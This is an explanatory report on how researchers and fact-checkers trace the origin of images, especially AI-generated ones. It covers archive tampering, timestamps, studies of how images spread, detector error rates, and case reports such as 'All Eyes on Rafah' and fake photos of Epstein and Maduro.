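The dispute began in January, when archive.today added code to its CAPTCHA page that made visitors' browsers flood a small blog with requests. Tom's Hardware identifies the blogger as Jani Patokallio. *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026), published in Wikipedia's own newspaper, gives the chronology. On 7 February, editors began a formal discussion about whether to keep using the archive, which English Wikipedia had cited almost 700,000 times. Their main reason for keeping it was that many sources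 survived nowhere else. On 18 February, evidence emerged that archive.today's operator had replaced one of their aliases with the blogger's name in some archived pages. Two days later, the editors agreed to stop using the site and remove the links.

Tom's Hardware reports that the changes affected captures of a third party's blog post, which Patokallio had mentioned in an article about the attack. The captured text later went back to what appears to be its original wording.

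Some editors thought the decision went too far. One objected that the discussion had closed just over seven hours after the tampering was reported, and that the only known case arose from a personal feud. That is a fair point about how common tampering was. The evidence concerns names in text, and nobody has shown that the operator changed a date or an image. A capture of Ben's post would have been an unlikely target.

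Still, an operator who can replace a name in a capture can also replace a picture. The operator had shown a willingness to alter captures, and readers could not detect such changes from the capture alone. A fact-checker who finds an important old copy only on archive.today should look for the same page in a second archive or for independent evidence of its date. The dispute shows why this helps, because one editor posted archived links to the altered pages so that others could inspect the changes.

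### Trusted timestamps and signed captures

An ordinary capture is only as reliable as the archive's operator. A *trusted timestamp* reduces that dependence by giving a third party evidence of the file's contents at a particular time. It works in four steps:

1. Someone computes a cryptographic hash of the file.
2. They send the hash, but not the file, to a timestamping authority.
3. The authority adds the current time, signs the hash and time together, and returns the signed result.
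4. Later, anyone with the file can compute its hash again and check that it matches, then check the signature.

If both checks succeed, the file existed by the time in the timestamp, provided the authority was honest and kept its signing key secure. Some systems also link each timestamp to the one before it and publish the latest link widely, so that even the authority can't backdate a timestamp unnoticed. OpenTimestamps, a free system created by Peter Todd, uses the Bitcoin blockchain as this public record.

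A timestamp gives only the latest date on which a file could have been created. Suppose Ana generates a picture of a flood that never happened and timestamps it on 3 March, and Ben timestamps a crop of it on 9 March. Both timestamps would be valid, although the flood is invented and Ben didn't make the picture. Someone could also timestamp a 1985 photograph today. Timestamps can't show that a file is authentic, that the person who timestamped it created it, or that it is recent.

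In signed archiving, the archive signs the page, its images and the capture time when it saves them, so any later change invalidates the signature. A dishonest operator could still alter the page and sign it again. If the archive also obtained an outside timestamp for the original capture, the operator couldn't produce an altered version with an equally early timestamp.

Neither measure proves that the website served the page. Legoktm (2026), in *Proposal for a dedicated archive site for Wikipedia*, suggests letting editors upload captures from their own browsers, and would like a cryptographic check that the editors haven't altered them. An ordinary encrypted connection doesn't provide this check, because the browser and the website share the keys that protect the data, so an editor could forge a convincing record. As a fallback, Legoktm suggests linking each upload to an editor's account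 so that Wikipedia can trace anyone who falsifies a page.

Whole pages are also hard to verify later, as Nelson (2018) argues in the talk *Blockchain Can Not Be Used To Verify Replayed Archived Web Pages*. Most archives rewrite a page's code when they display it, and they may choose different captures of its images on different visits, so the displayed page's hash can change even if nobody has tampered with the stored files. Timestamping the stored files avoids this problem, and Todd did so for files at the Internet Archive in 2017.

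Individual image files are easier to verify because an archive doesn't need to rewrite them. But a timestamp on Ana's file wouldn't match a copy that a platform had recompressed. A fact-checker with Ben's crop would need Ana's original file to use her timestamp, and would then have to compare the two pictures to show that one came from the other.

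## Large-scale studies of how images spread on platforms

Fact-checkers usually trace one image at a time. To study how images move between platforms, researchers collect up to millions of posts and use software to find the copies. This can reveal patterns that no single case would show, such as which communities tend to spread images to others, but there are too many matches and dates to check them all by eye.

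### The usual method

The full process has six steps, though many studies skip some of them:

1. Collect posts through a platform's data service, by scraping, or from somebody else's archive.
2. Compute a fingerprint of every image.
3. Group images with similar fingerprints into clusters, each of which should contain the variants of one picture.
4. Classify the images as AI-generated or not.
5. Sort each cluster by the time of posting.
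6. Compare the platforms, for example by counting how often each one had a picture first.

Errors at each step carry over into the next. Suppose people share 100 copies of Ana's image of the flooded station. Forty are in private messages, and users delete another ten before the researchers collect anything. If the fingerprints match 80% of the remaining 50, the cluster contains 40 copies. If every copy was equally likely to go missing, the chance that the cluster includes the true first copy is only 40%. The software will still report the oldest copy in the cluster as the first.

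Researchers who test every copy of an AI-generated image separately may label the same picture inconsistently. If their detector catches 55% of AI images, they would label about 22 of 40 copies as AI-generated and the rest as real. If they test one representative copy instead, a single mistake mislabels all of them.

### Memes before image generators

The best-known precedent, *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities* (Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues, 2018), appeared before text-to-image generators reached the public. It examines memes, pictures that people copy and alter to make jokes or political points. The dataset contains 160 million images from 2.6 billion posts made between July 2016 and July 2017 on Twitter, Reddit, the social network Gab and /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan.

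"On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities" traced memes across Twitter, Reddit, Gab and 4chan's /pol/ board. The researchers fingerprinted the images with pHash and clustered those from three fringe communities, /pol/, Gab and The_Donald, a Reddit forum for supporters of Donald Trump. They then searched Know Your Meme, an online encyclopaedia of memes, for a match to the most typical image in each cluster. Finally, they searched all four platforms for images whose fingerprints differed from a typical image by at most 8 of 64 bits.

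They chose the clustering threshold by trying several on the images from /pol/:

| Maximum distance in bits | Share of images placed in a cluster | Clusters (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 30,300 |
| 4 | 22% | 34,100 |
| 6 | 27% | 37,300 |
| 8 | 37% | 38,900 |
| 10 | 72% | 30,700 |

At 10 bits, far more images were clustered, but a manual check showed many false matches. The number of clusters also fell, probably because unrelated ones had merged. At 8 bits, false matches were below 3%.

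The chosen threshold left out nearly two-thirds of the images. Zannettou and colleagues think these were mostly one-off pictures. However, their algorithm needed about five similar images to start a cluster, so it would also have discarded a picture with only two or three copies. A newly generated fake may have no more copies than that when a fact-checker needs to trace it.

To estimate how communities influenced each other, the researchers used a *Hawkes process*, a statistical model in which each post temporarily raises the chance of further posts, both in its own community and elsewhere. Each community has a background rate, which covers new memes and memes from outside the data. When a meme appears, the model divides the credit between the background rate and earlier posts in proportion to their influence. For example, if a meme appears on Twitter when the background rate is 0.2, the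 influence of an earlier Reddit post is 0.5 and that of a 4chan post is 0.3, then Reddit gets 50% of the credit, 4chan 30% and Twitter 20%. The model then passes Reddit's share back to whatever probably caused the Reddit post.

By this measure, every 100 memes posted on The_Donald led to about 46 posts in the other communities. The figure was 12 for the rest of Reddit and 4 for /pol/. But /pol/ posted so many memes that it was still the largest outside influence on Reddit, Gab and The_Donald.

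This is better than crediting whichever community posted first, but the result is still a probability inferred from timing. Zannettou and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know where anyone saw a meme before sharing it. If two communities copied a meme from Facebook, which the data did not cover, the model could wrongly identify the earlier community as the later one's source.

Uneven collection adds another bias, because the researchers had an archive of all the threads on /pol/ but only a 1% sample of Twitter. If ten people tweeted a picture before it reached /pol/, there was only about a 10% chance that the sample included any of those tweets. Otherwise, /pol/ would seem to have had the picture first.

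Human research doesn't always find where a meme first appeared either. Know Your Meme's entries record the platform of origin, which was unknown for 28% of memes.

### WhatsApp groups and the wider web

WhatsApp is harder to study because most of its messages are private. Researchers in the late 2010s searched the web for public invitation links to political groups, joined the groups, and collected what members posted. *Helping Fact-Checkers Identify Fake News Stories Shared through Images on WhatsApp* (2023) describes one such collection from Brazil's 2018 election, with 4,524 distinct images shared by 17,465 users in 414 groups.

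The collectors counted two images as copies only if their pHash codes were identical. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019) used the same method for groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. This method avoids many false matches but counts many cropped copies as new pictures. A picture can therefore seem less popular than it was, and can seem to have arrived later than it did if the earliest copy was cropped.

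Researchers studying Brazilian WhatsApp groups also compared when an image first appeared in their groups with when it first appeared on the web. Each date is only that of the earliest known copy on its platform, so the true order could be the reverse. Suppose they found a picture in a group on 5 October and on a website on 7 October. It might already have been on an unindexed page on 3 October, or in a group they hadn't joined on 1 October. The comparison is also biased towards finding that images appeared on WhatsApp first, because the researchers had exact times for messages, whereas the date found for a web copy can be later than its publication.

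*A Hierarchical Network-Oriented Analysis of User Participation in Misinformation Spread on WhatsApp* (2021) summarises earlier work which found that images already identified as fake spread much faster than other images and reached many more users. Selection may explain part of that difference, since fact-checkers tend to investigate pictures that are already popular.

Finding more copies of a known fake is easier than finding its source. *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?* (2020) describes a search using PDQ for 135 images from Brazil and 205 from India that fact-checkers had found misleading, across more than 400 Brazilian and 4,200 Indian groups. A match is useful even if no one knows who first posted the image.

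The largest of these collections contained 1.6 million images posted in over 5,000 Indian political groups between October 2018 and June 2019. For *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups*, Garimella and Eckles (2020) asked three journalists to judge 2,500 of the images, and estimated from their answers that about 13% of image shares were misinformation. An estimated 42% of shares were of images on which the journalists couldn't reach a clear verdict. About 34% of the misinformation images were old pictures taken out of context, the kind that reverse search handles best.

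These groups weren't a representative sample of WhatsApp. Almost a quarter supported India's ruling party or were religious groups loosely aligned with it, while 5% belonged to the main opposition party. The sample included no private family or neighbourhood chats.

### Counting AI-generated images

Most recent studies of AI images on social media measure how common the images are, who posts them or what they look like. These studies don't track copies of an image from one account to another.

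*Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examines 24.7 million posts about the US presidential election from July to September 2024. The researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether each of about 2.5 million images was AI-generated, and it gave a usable answer for roughly 90%. It classified 12.33% of the images as AI-generated. A tenth of the users who shared images accounted for 80% of the images classified as AI-generated.

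These figures measure how often accounts share generated images, not who made them. An account that posts the same generated picture fifty times counts as a heavy sharer, as does one that posts fifty different pictures, even if it made none of them.

The 12.33% also depends on GPT-4o's error rate. Chen and colleagues tested the model on 2,400 images, half of them AI-generated, and it scored 0.96 on F1, a measure that takes account of both missed AI images and false alarms. Suppose it caught 96% of AI images and wrongly flagged 4% of real ones. The true share would then be

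(12.33 − 4) / (96 − 4) ≈ 9%

because many of the flagged images would be false alarms. The test images came from a general web collection and from known generators, so the error rate may have been higher on election posts, which include screenshots, posters and memes.

Evidence from X suggests that the false-alarm rate could be much higher. For *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) built a dataset of posts that users had challenged through Community Notes, X's system for adding corrections. They tested six detectors on about 21,700 images, half AI-generated and half real but miscaptioned. The detectors caught between 41% and 70% of the AI images and wrongly flagged between 15% and 31% of the real ones. With a false-alarm rate of 15%, a collection containing no AI images would appear to be 15% AI-generated, more than the 12.33% that Chen and colleagues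 found. GPT-4o wasn't among the six detectors, so these rates can't be used to correct that figure, but they show that it deserves little confidence without a test on the election images themselves.

Detectors also got worse at recognising AI images as generators improved. One detector, RINE, caught 75% of AI images in early 2023 but only 39% in late 2025. If the true share of AI images on a platform had doubled from 10% to 20% over that period, the share of all images that RINE correctly flagged would have risen only from about 7.5% to about 8%, and a researcher relying on it could have missed almost all of the increase.

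The labels in this test have errors too. The researchers assigned them using an AI model and keywords in the notes, and a manual check agreed with 91% of the labels for AI images. Some notes cited answers from chatbots such as Grok as evidence. The dataset also leaves out deleted posts and posts from suspended accounts. AI-generated pictures made up 16% of its image entries, which cover only surviving posts that somebody had challenged, not all images on X.

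Detectors do poorly on social media images partly because of how they are trained. In *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, Konstantinidou, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 images from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X as the platforms had compressed them. They measured how often a detector scored a random AI image above a random real one. A version of the detector RINE trained only on laboratory data did so 95% of the time on a standard benchmark but 84% on the social media images. After the researchers added AI images from Twitter and more real photographs to the training data, the figures rose to 99% and 98%. However, they had removed memes, screenshots and text-heavy images, which are common in political posts.

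Researchers can also avoid detector errors by starting with accounts that say they post AI images. Peng, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Synthetic Realities*, gathered 30,824 images this way from Instagram and X and examined a sample by hand. Fewer than 9% of the photorealistic ones had a visible flaw, and at most 1.5% had a visible AI watermark. But people who openly post AI art may make different pictures from people who want to deceive, and the researchers did not look for copies of the images elsewhere.

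### Linking copies of AI-generated images

Two studies connected copies of images, on a much smaller scale than the meme research. In *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces*, Gaba and De Cristofaro (2025) compared images from /pol/ threads about "memetic warfare" with those from an X account known for reposting /pol/ content. They collected about 900 images from April to July 2024, over 800 of them from the X account. A detector classified 100 as AI-generated, of which 66 were unique.

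The researchers matched the two sets of images with pHash and report that some appeared in both, but not how many. The account's reputation makes the overlap unsurprising. It is also the main evidence that the images spread from 4chan to X, since a pHash match doesn't show where an image appeared first.

Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil (2025), in *When GenAI Meets Fake News*, examined 5,660 posts from five Reddit communities. They grouped these into 1,804 *cascades*, sets of posts sharing the same picture. They linked two posts if both used the same image address, if one was a *crosspost* (Reddit's built-in way of sharing a post in another community), or if the same author had posted visually similar content twice. This method would probably have missed a picture that one user saved from another's post and uploaded again, because the copy would have had a new address.

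The researchers then connected each post to its presumed source. For crossposts, they used the source listed in the crosspost. For every other post, they chose the previous post in the cascade, assuming that each post was copied from the one before it.

Linking each post to the one before it can greatly distort a cascade's shape. If 26 people independently copy one original post, each copy is one step from the original, and the average distance between any two of the 27 posts is about 1.9 steps. Linking the same posts in sequence instead produces a chain 26 steps long, with an average distance of about 9.3. Chauhan and colleagues use this average distance to measure how far a picture spread from person to person. They report that cascades flagged as both AI-generated and misinformation had an average of 26.96 posts and an average depth of 25.96. In all four of their categories, the average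 depth is exactly one less than the average size, as it would be if every cascade were a single chain, so the depth adds no information about who copied whom.

One study's model predicted a cascade's spread almost perfectly, but its strongest predictors were the numbers of posts flagged as AI-generated or misinformation. A larger cascade can contain more flagged posts, so these counts partly reflected the spread they were used to predict.

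The AI labels are also doubtful. Posts flagged as AI-generated were over 1,300 days old on average, which dates them to around the start of 2022, before text-to-image generators were widely available. Some may be older deepfakes, but others are probably ordinary pictures that the detector misclassified.

No published study appears to have followed AI-generated images across several major platforms on the scale of the 2018 meme research.

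### Access to platform data

Data for these studies became harder to get in August 2024, when Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for searching public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open to approved academic and nonprofit researchers, which excludes most newsrooms.

X ended free access to its data interface in 2023. Its $5,000-a-month plan then let researchers retrieve a million posts a month, so collecting the 24.7 million election posts that way would have taken about two years and cost over $120,000. Peng and colleagues downloaded their X images by hand after the change. Gaba and De Cristofaro had to collect from the account's media tab because of X's defences against scraping, and an archive of 4chan blocked their software completely.

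The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to let eligible researchers, including those at nonprofits, use publicly accessible data to study risks to society there. Since October 2025, vetted researchers have also been able to request non-public data from these platforms through a national regulator. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

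The second route could help with tracing if a platform has kept upload times, records of deleted posts or its own fingerprint matches. It can't supply images from encrypted chats that the company can't read. Small forums such as 4chan fall below the size threshold, so a researcher could get good data from a large platform and still have none from the site where a picture first appeared.

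## Case reports: individual images traced by journalists and fact-checkers

A journalist tracing a single image can ask each account that posted it where it got the picture, which a researcher with a million posts can't do. The answers sometimes resolve questions that no search engine could.

### "All Eyes on Rafah"

In February 2024, a World Health Organization official told a news conference that all eyes were on Rafah, the city in southern Gaza where hundreds of thousands of displaced people were sheltering. According to DW's *'All eyes on Rafah'* (2024), this was the first use of the phrase that became a slogan. Zila AbKa, a science teacher in Malaysian Borneo who makes AI art as a hobby, then asked Microsoft's Image Creator for a picture of a camp in which white tents spelled out the phrase. She added two visible marks, one labelling the picture as AI-generated and the other naming her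 as its creator. On 14 February she posted it to Prompters Malaya, a Facebook group where about 250,000 people, mostly Malaysians, share AI-generated art.

In late May, after an Israeli strike on Rafah killed dozens of people, a very similar picture spread across Instagram. It showed the tents from higher up, with snow-capped mountains behind them. Amirul Shah, a 21-year-old student in Kuala Lumpur, had posted it as a template, an Instagram feature that lets other people share a picture from their own accounts by tapping a button. Celebrities including the singer Dua Lipa shared it, and the total reached nearly 50 million shares. This version had neither of AbKa's marks, only the name of Shah's photography account.

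Bobby Allyn, a reporter for the American radio network NPR, interviewed both artists who claim credit for the image for *‘All eyes on Rafah’ is the Internet's most viral AI image*, carried by Michigan Public. He doesn't mention a reverse image search. In *2 artists claim credit for ‘All eyes on Rafah’*, he told listeners that he had dug around online and "stumbled upon" the Facebook group. Other journalists found the same post. The technology site 404 Media reported it in *Viral ‘All Eyes on Rafah’ Image Came From Facebook Group*, and Selvam (2024) named AbKa on 31 May in *Malaysian woman behind viral 'All Eyes on Rafah' AI image*.

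The date of the group post is the firmest evidence in the case, because it shows that the central part of the picture existed more than three months before Shah's version spread. If the slogan does date from February, AbKa's picture was at most two weeks old when she posted it, which left little time for somebody else to have made an earlier version. But the post doesn't show that Shah ever saw it.

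AbKa zoomed in on the viral picture and found the same lettering and arrangement of tents as in her own, except in the part that somebody had added. NPR also found that the size of the words, the position of each letter and the clusters of tents beside them were identical. Separately generated pictures wouldn't share the position of every tent, so one must derive from the other, or both from a common source. AbKa's was public in February and Shah told NPR that he had made his recently, so his is almost certainly a variant of hers. The dates matter because software that compared only the pixels could easily have put the two in the wrong order, as it tends to do when AI has extended a picture.

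AbKa also thought Shah had made the wider version by cropping her picture just above her marks, then using an AI tool to extend the background. She tried this on her own copy and got results strikingly similar to the viral picture. Her test shows that the method works and could have removed the marks, but not that Shah used it. AbKa had an interest in the outcome, and the similarity is a judgement by eye.

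NPR instead tested Shah's explanation by asking Image Creator dozens of times for an aerial picture of Rafah with the slogan among the tents. Nothing came close to the viral version, and most attempts misspelled the phrase. This counts against a coincidence but does not rule one out. For example, 50 attempts that each had a one-in-twenty chance of a match would all fail about 8% of the time. NPR also wrote its own prompt, and Microsoft could have changed the generator since February. Technologists gave NPR a better argument, that a generator is exceedingly unlikely to make exactly the same image twice. Generators of this kind start from random noise, so even an identical prompt normally produces a new arrangement of tents.

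The interviews added evidence that wasn't in the pictures. AbKa talked to Allyn for days over WhatsApp, named the tool she had used and explained why she had made the picture. Shah said he had been experimenting with an AI image generator, probably Image Creator, though he couldn't remember. He denied copying AbKa's picture or even seeing it, and when NPR pressed him, he blocked the reporter. Blocking the reporter doesn't prove that he copied the picture, since a student facing sudden international attention might have other reasons to stop talking. The AI experts Allyn consulted all thought Shah had copied AbKa's picture.

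Shah's denial is hard to reconcile with the matching tents, but somebody else could have cropped and extended AbKa's picture, and Shah could have found the result and added his own mark. Neither he nor AbKa raised this possibility. If it is what happened, Shah's claim to have generated the image was false, even though he had never seen AbKa's post. AbKa's picture is almost certainly the parent image, but the evidence does not show who extended it. Microsoft's records might have shown what each account had generated, but NPR does not report having seen any.

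### Finding the maker's own post

A fake photograph of the financier Jeffrey Epstein, who died in 2019, was much easier to find than AbKa's picture, which took some luck. On 5 February 2026, two posts on X, each with at least five million views, presented a bearded man in sunglasses as Epstein, alive in Tel Aviv. Tuquero (2026), in *Was Jeffrey Epstein recently spotted in Tel Aviv?*, checked the picture for the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. A reverse image search led to a Reddit forum for AI images, where a user had posted it on 1 February.

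Many of the viral posts cropped the purported image of Epstein in Israel, but the uncropped copy on Reddit had the Gemini logo in the corner. On 6 February, the Reddit user confirmed in a comment that they had made it with Gemini and hadn't expected it to go so viral. Atkinson (2026) traced the image the same way for the Australian news agency AAP in *Purported image of Epstein in Israel is AI-generated*. Google Images reported a SynthID watermark when she uploaded the uncropped version.

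The search worked because the user had posted openly in a forum for AI images and a search engine had indexed the post within five days. It recovered the part of the picture with the logo and led to the person who had made the picture and could explain how. The Reddit account was pseudonymous, so the search did not reveal the person's name.

A viral picture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader whom US forces seized on 3 January 2026, shows how image searches and watermark checks can complement each other. EBU Spotlight's *How AI fakes outpaced reality in the Maduro raid* (2026) reports that members of its verification network used SynthID to debunk the picture before official confirmation came. But Full Fact found several versions online, some blurrier or slightly tilted, and Google's image search detected the watermark in only some of them. Cropping, filters or screenshots may have damaged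 it in the others. PolitiFact therefore looked for uncropped versions and checked those.

The watermark identified Google's tools but not the person who used them. Tal Hagin, an analyst who works with publicly available information, traced the picture to X user Ian Weber. Fact Crescendo's *Viral Image of Maduro’s Arrest Is AI-Generated, Capture Is Real* dates Weber's post to 3 January, and two days later Weber wrote on X that he had created the picture with AI. He then named the generator, Nano Banana Pro, in an interview with the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) published by Malay Mail (2026), and shared a screenshot of the chat containing his prompt.

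Anyone can fake a screenshot of a chat, and people do claim credit for viral pictures they didn't make. Weber's story is credible because it fits the watermark and the date on his post, neither of which he controlled. His account had fewer than 100 followers, so a researcher who sampled only popular accounts would have missed him.

### When a watermark check is enough

In June 2026, social media users shared what looked like an old photograph of a woman carrying a British merchant on her back, with captions dating it to 1903. Thompson (2026) searched for the image with Google Lens for the Lead Stories article *FAKE Photo Labeled With Recycled Caption 'Bengali Woman Carrying A British Merchant'* and found only social media posts, none from before that month.

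The lack of search results was stronger evidence of a fake than it would have been for a new photograph, but it wasn't conclusive, because a picture from 1903 could have stayed in a family album. Thompson settled the question with OpenAI's public checker, which found a SynthID watermark and attributed the picture to OpenAI's tools.

She also compared copies of the image. A version posted on X on 25 June was a vertical crop. An Instagram post from 17 June had a wider picture, with two more figures in the background. Its author had edited the caption to apologise for sharing an AI-generated image, without saying who made it. A copy posted to Facebook on 18 June had a high enough resolution to show the man's malformed hands and his shoes, which had no visible laces.

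Searching for the caption instead of the picture led to a different photograph, a real one from about 1903 that somebody had uploaded to Wikimedia Commons in 2013. People had copied its caption and attached it to the fake, so only the caption had a traceable history. A less careful reader who saw the date and the matching caption might have taken the fake for another view of a documented scene.

Some fact checks now involve almost no tracing. In *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, Payne (2026) relied mainly on OpenAI's checker. He also listed visual oddities, such as tangled tubes, and searched two news sites for reports that the US senator was on life support. He did not identify who made the image or find the first post, and he didn't need to, because the question was whether the photograph was real. Snopes writes in a newsletter that SynthID appears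 in "practically all" of its stories debunking fake images because it is convenient, but Snopes advises against using the watermark as the only source.

Tracing an image can add evidence to a watermark check, even when it leads to an anonymous site. In August 2026, X users passed off a generated portrait as the face of a woman filmed waving at migrants in Ceuta, a Spanish town in North Africa. OpenAI's checker attributed the portrait to the company's tools. Malashenko (2026), in *It's FAKE Photo Of Woman Waving At Migrants In Spanish Ceuta*, then found an earlier copy on 4chan with the word "prompt" in its caption. The post confirmed that the picture had circulated as an AI creation before X users presented it as a photograph. Because 4chan users post anonymously, the picture could not be traced further.

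### Clearing real photographs

People also dismiss real photographs as AI-generated. Tracing has an advantage in these cases because there is a photographer to find. Before China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Egypt in September 2026, a digital billboard in Cairo welcomed him as president of the Republic of China, Taiwan's formal name. The mistake seemed too embarrassing to be true, and some AI detectors classified a picture of the billboard as probably fabricated.

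Annie Lab's *Cairo billboard to welcome Xi Jinping initially omitted ‘People’s’ from China’s name* (2026) traced the picture to AFP photographer Khaled Desouki. AFP dates it to 31 August. The fact-checkers then found a video of the billboard with the same wording on the Facebook page of the Chinese foreign ministry's office in Macao, which is unlikely to have invented the mistake. The temperature display above the billboard showed a different reading in the video, so the picture and the video were taken at different times. Footage from 1 September shows the corrected name, which explains why later pictures seemed to contradict the first one.

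The video matters as much as the photographer's name. When a search ends at a news agency, readers learn who vouches for the picture but still have to trust the agency. The video, a second recording from an unconnected source, shows that the billboard existed.

Older photographs can be easier to trace. In July 2026, social media users doubted that pictures of the footballer Lionel Messi bathing the future star Lamine Yamal as a baby were real. Dubawa's *Photos of Messi bathing and carrying baby Lamine Yamal, not AI-generated* (2026) traced them through Google Images to the photographer, Joan Monfort. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, confirmed that he had taken them at a fundraising photoshoot more than 18 years earlier.

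A new photograph with only one source is much harder to verify. On 12 July 2026, Mitch McConnell's office released a picture of the senator with his wife in a rehabilitation facility. Some people said it was AI-generated, and others said it came from his hospital stay in 2023. The chatbot Grok supported the second theory, calling the picture exactly the same as one from that stay. McCullough (2026), in *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, found no copy from before 12 July. He found photographs from May 2023 in which McConnell wore the same checked shirt, but they showed him in the Capitol.

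The newspaper in McConnell's hand was a better clue than the empty search. A media reporter at The Washington Post matched it to the paper's sports page for 12 July, the day McConnell's office released the photograph. Unless somebody altered that part of the picture, the 2023 theory is impossible. Two forensic experts found no sign of AI generation, and Google's and OpenAI's checkers detected nothing.

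McConnell's website displayed a version of the picture with the top and bottom cut off, which some users took for the "original" from 2023. Matthew Stamm, one of the experts, thought it was a crop of the larger picture. He also told PolitiFact that there is no ironclad way to establish when a photograph was taken once it has circulated online.

### Whether generated images have originals to find

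The classic way to expose a doctored photograph is to show readers the unaltered version. For *AMMEBA*, a large survey of fact checks that ended in 2023, Dufour and colleagues measured how often fact-checkers do this. Trained raters recorded whether each fact check mentioned a reverse image search and whether the search had succeeded. For manipulated pictures, they also noted whether the article showed the unaltered version.

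Dufour and colleagues describe reverse searches as common. Fact checks of manipulated images often included an unaltered version, but the share that did so was falling, especially in 2023, when AI-generated images became common. The researchers suggest that AI-generated images partly explain the decline, because an image made "out of whole cloth" has no original for a reverse search to find.

The argument plausibly explains the trend. Suppose fact-checkers can show an original for 60% of conventionally edited pictures and for no AI-generated ones. If AI-generated images grow from none of the manipulated pictures to a third of them, the share of manipulated pictures with an identified original falls from 60% to 40%, even though fact-checkers search as well as before.

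Some AI images do have an original, though. *AMMEBA*'s raters were told to count an image as AI-generated if AI had made it "in whole or in part", and a partly generated picture can easily have an original. In January 2026 the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, had posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) reports that Noem's post and a statement from Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was at the scene, showed what somebody had changed, whereas Gemini gave conflicting answers.

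Researchers found another parent image during the war between the US, Israel and Iran. The Tehran Times, an Iranian newspaper, posted a satellite picture that supposedly showed destroyed American radar equipment in Qatar. According to AFP's report in Dawn, it was an AI-altered version of a Google Earth image from the previous year that showed a base in Bahrain. A row of cars stood in identical positions in both pictures. Two separate pictures would be very unlikely to share such a detail, as with the tents in the Rafah case.

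The Express Tribune's *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of US-Israel war on Iran* (2026) describes authentic images that people had "enhanced" with AI, subtly distorting what they showed. A fact-checker can look for the unenhanced version, as they would look for the original of a conventionally edited photograph.

Wholly generated pictures have no unaltered photograph behind them, as Dufour and colleagues point out, but a search can still find an earlier copy that serves much the same purpose. The uncropped Epstein picture had a logo and came from a forum for AI images, and readers learned more from those facts than from any analysis of the cropped version. The viral Rafah picture was even derived from an earlier image, which was also AI-generated. Someone tracing a suspected AI image should therefore keep looking for a wider version or an honest caption, even if no matching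 photograph turns up.

### Who identified the maker

The cases also differ in whether anybody learned who made the picture. In October 2025 a generated photograph appeared to show Zaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker caught up in a corruption scandal, walking in Portugal. VERA Files' *‘Zaldy Co in Portugal’ photo AI-GENERATED* (2025) used a reverse search to trace the image to a Facebook group, much like AbKa's, where AI enthusiasts share their prompts. NDTV's *When AI Tries To Identify AI* (2025) reports that AFP tracked down the maker, a web developer who said he had created it "for fun" with Google's image generator.

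The other picture supposedly showed the funeral of Iranian schoolchildren killed in a missile strike in February 2026. Full Fact obtained a statement from the account behind the earliest copy it could find, which said it had "shared the AI-generated photo symbolically". Sharing the picture doesn't mean the account made it, so the maker remains unknown.

| Generated image | Where the earliest reported copy appeared | What identified the maker |
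|---|---|---|
| "All Eyes on Rafah", AbKa's version | Facebook group for AI art | Her name on the picture and an interview |
| Zaldy Co in Portugal | Facebook group for AI enthusiasts | An interview |
| Maduro in custody | X | His own post and an interview |
| Epstein in Tel Aviv | Reddit forum for AI images | A comment by the user who posted it |
| Iranian funeral | An online account | Maker unknown |
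| "1903" photograph | Instagram | Maker unknown |
| McConnell on life support | X | Maker unknown |
| Woman in Ceuta | 4chan | Maker unknown |

Journalists identified a maker, or at least a maker's account, for four of the eight pictures. In three cases the maker gave an interview, and in the fourth the maker confirmed creating the picture in a public comment. Searches helped find the makers, but none established authorship without such a statement.

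All four makers had also posted openly, and none seems to have tried to hide their use of AI. AbKa had labelled her picture, and Co's maker told AFP that he added a label after seeing how many people were sharing it. Somebody running a disinformation campaign would have little reason to answer a reporter's messages. These cases therefore provide little evidence of how often journalists could identify a maker who wanted to stay hidden.

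### The searches that nobody publishes

Eight selected cases can't show how often tracing succeeds, and neither can a larger collection of fact checks, because few fact checks mention failed searches. Dufour and colleagues call this underreporting a "file-drawer effect", and the resulting bias could be large. Suppose fact-checkers search for 100 generated pictures and find a useful earlier copy of 30. If they report 27 of those successes but only seven of the 70 failures, readers see 27 successes in 34 reported searches, or 79%, when the true rate is 30%.

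Thompson and McCullough published searches that found no earlier copies, but both had other evidence for a verdict, from a watermark in one case and forensic experts in the other. If watermark checks let people reach a verdict without a successful trace, fact-checkers may publish more failed searches. They may also stop searching sooner, as Payne's article suggests, and so have no failed search to report.

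*AMMEBA*'s raters also skipped fact checks that found a claim to be true, so the survey would leave out a case like the Cairo billboard, which Annie Lab marked as verified. The survey covers only fact checks in English, but several of these pictures first circulated in Malay, Spanish or Filipino communities.

A better estimate would require fact-checkers to start a log entry for every search before they know the result, then record the engine, the copy they uploaded and what came back. They would also need to save the posts promptly. Dufour and colleagues found that links to the original false claims stopped working at the highest rate just after a fact check came out, so anyone repeating an old trace may find the evidence gone.

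## Fingerprint registries and provider logs: designs for recovering lost provenance

Microsoft's records might have shown whether anyone used its generator to extend the Rafah picture, but journalists can't normally search a provider's records. Several groups have designed systems that would allow such searches. The user still submits a copy of the image, but the software compares it with records made when the generator produced each image, not with images a crawler later found on the open web.

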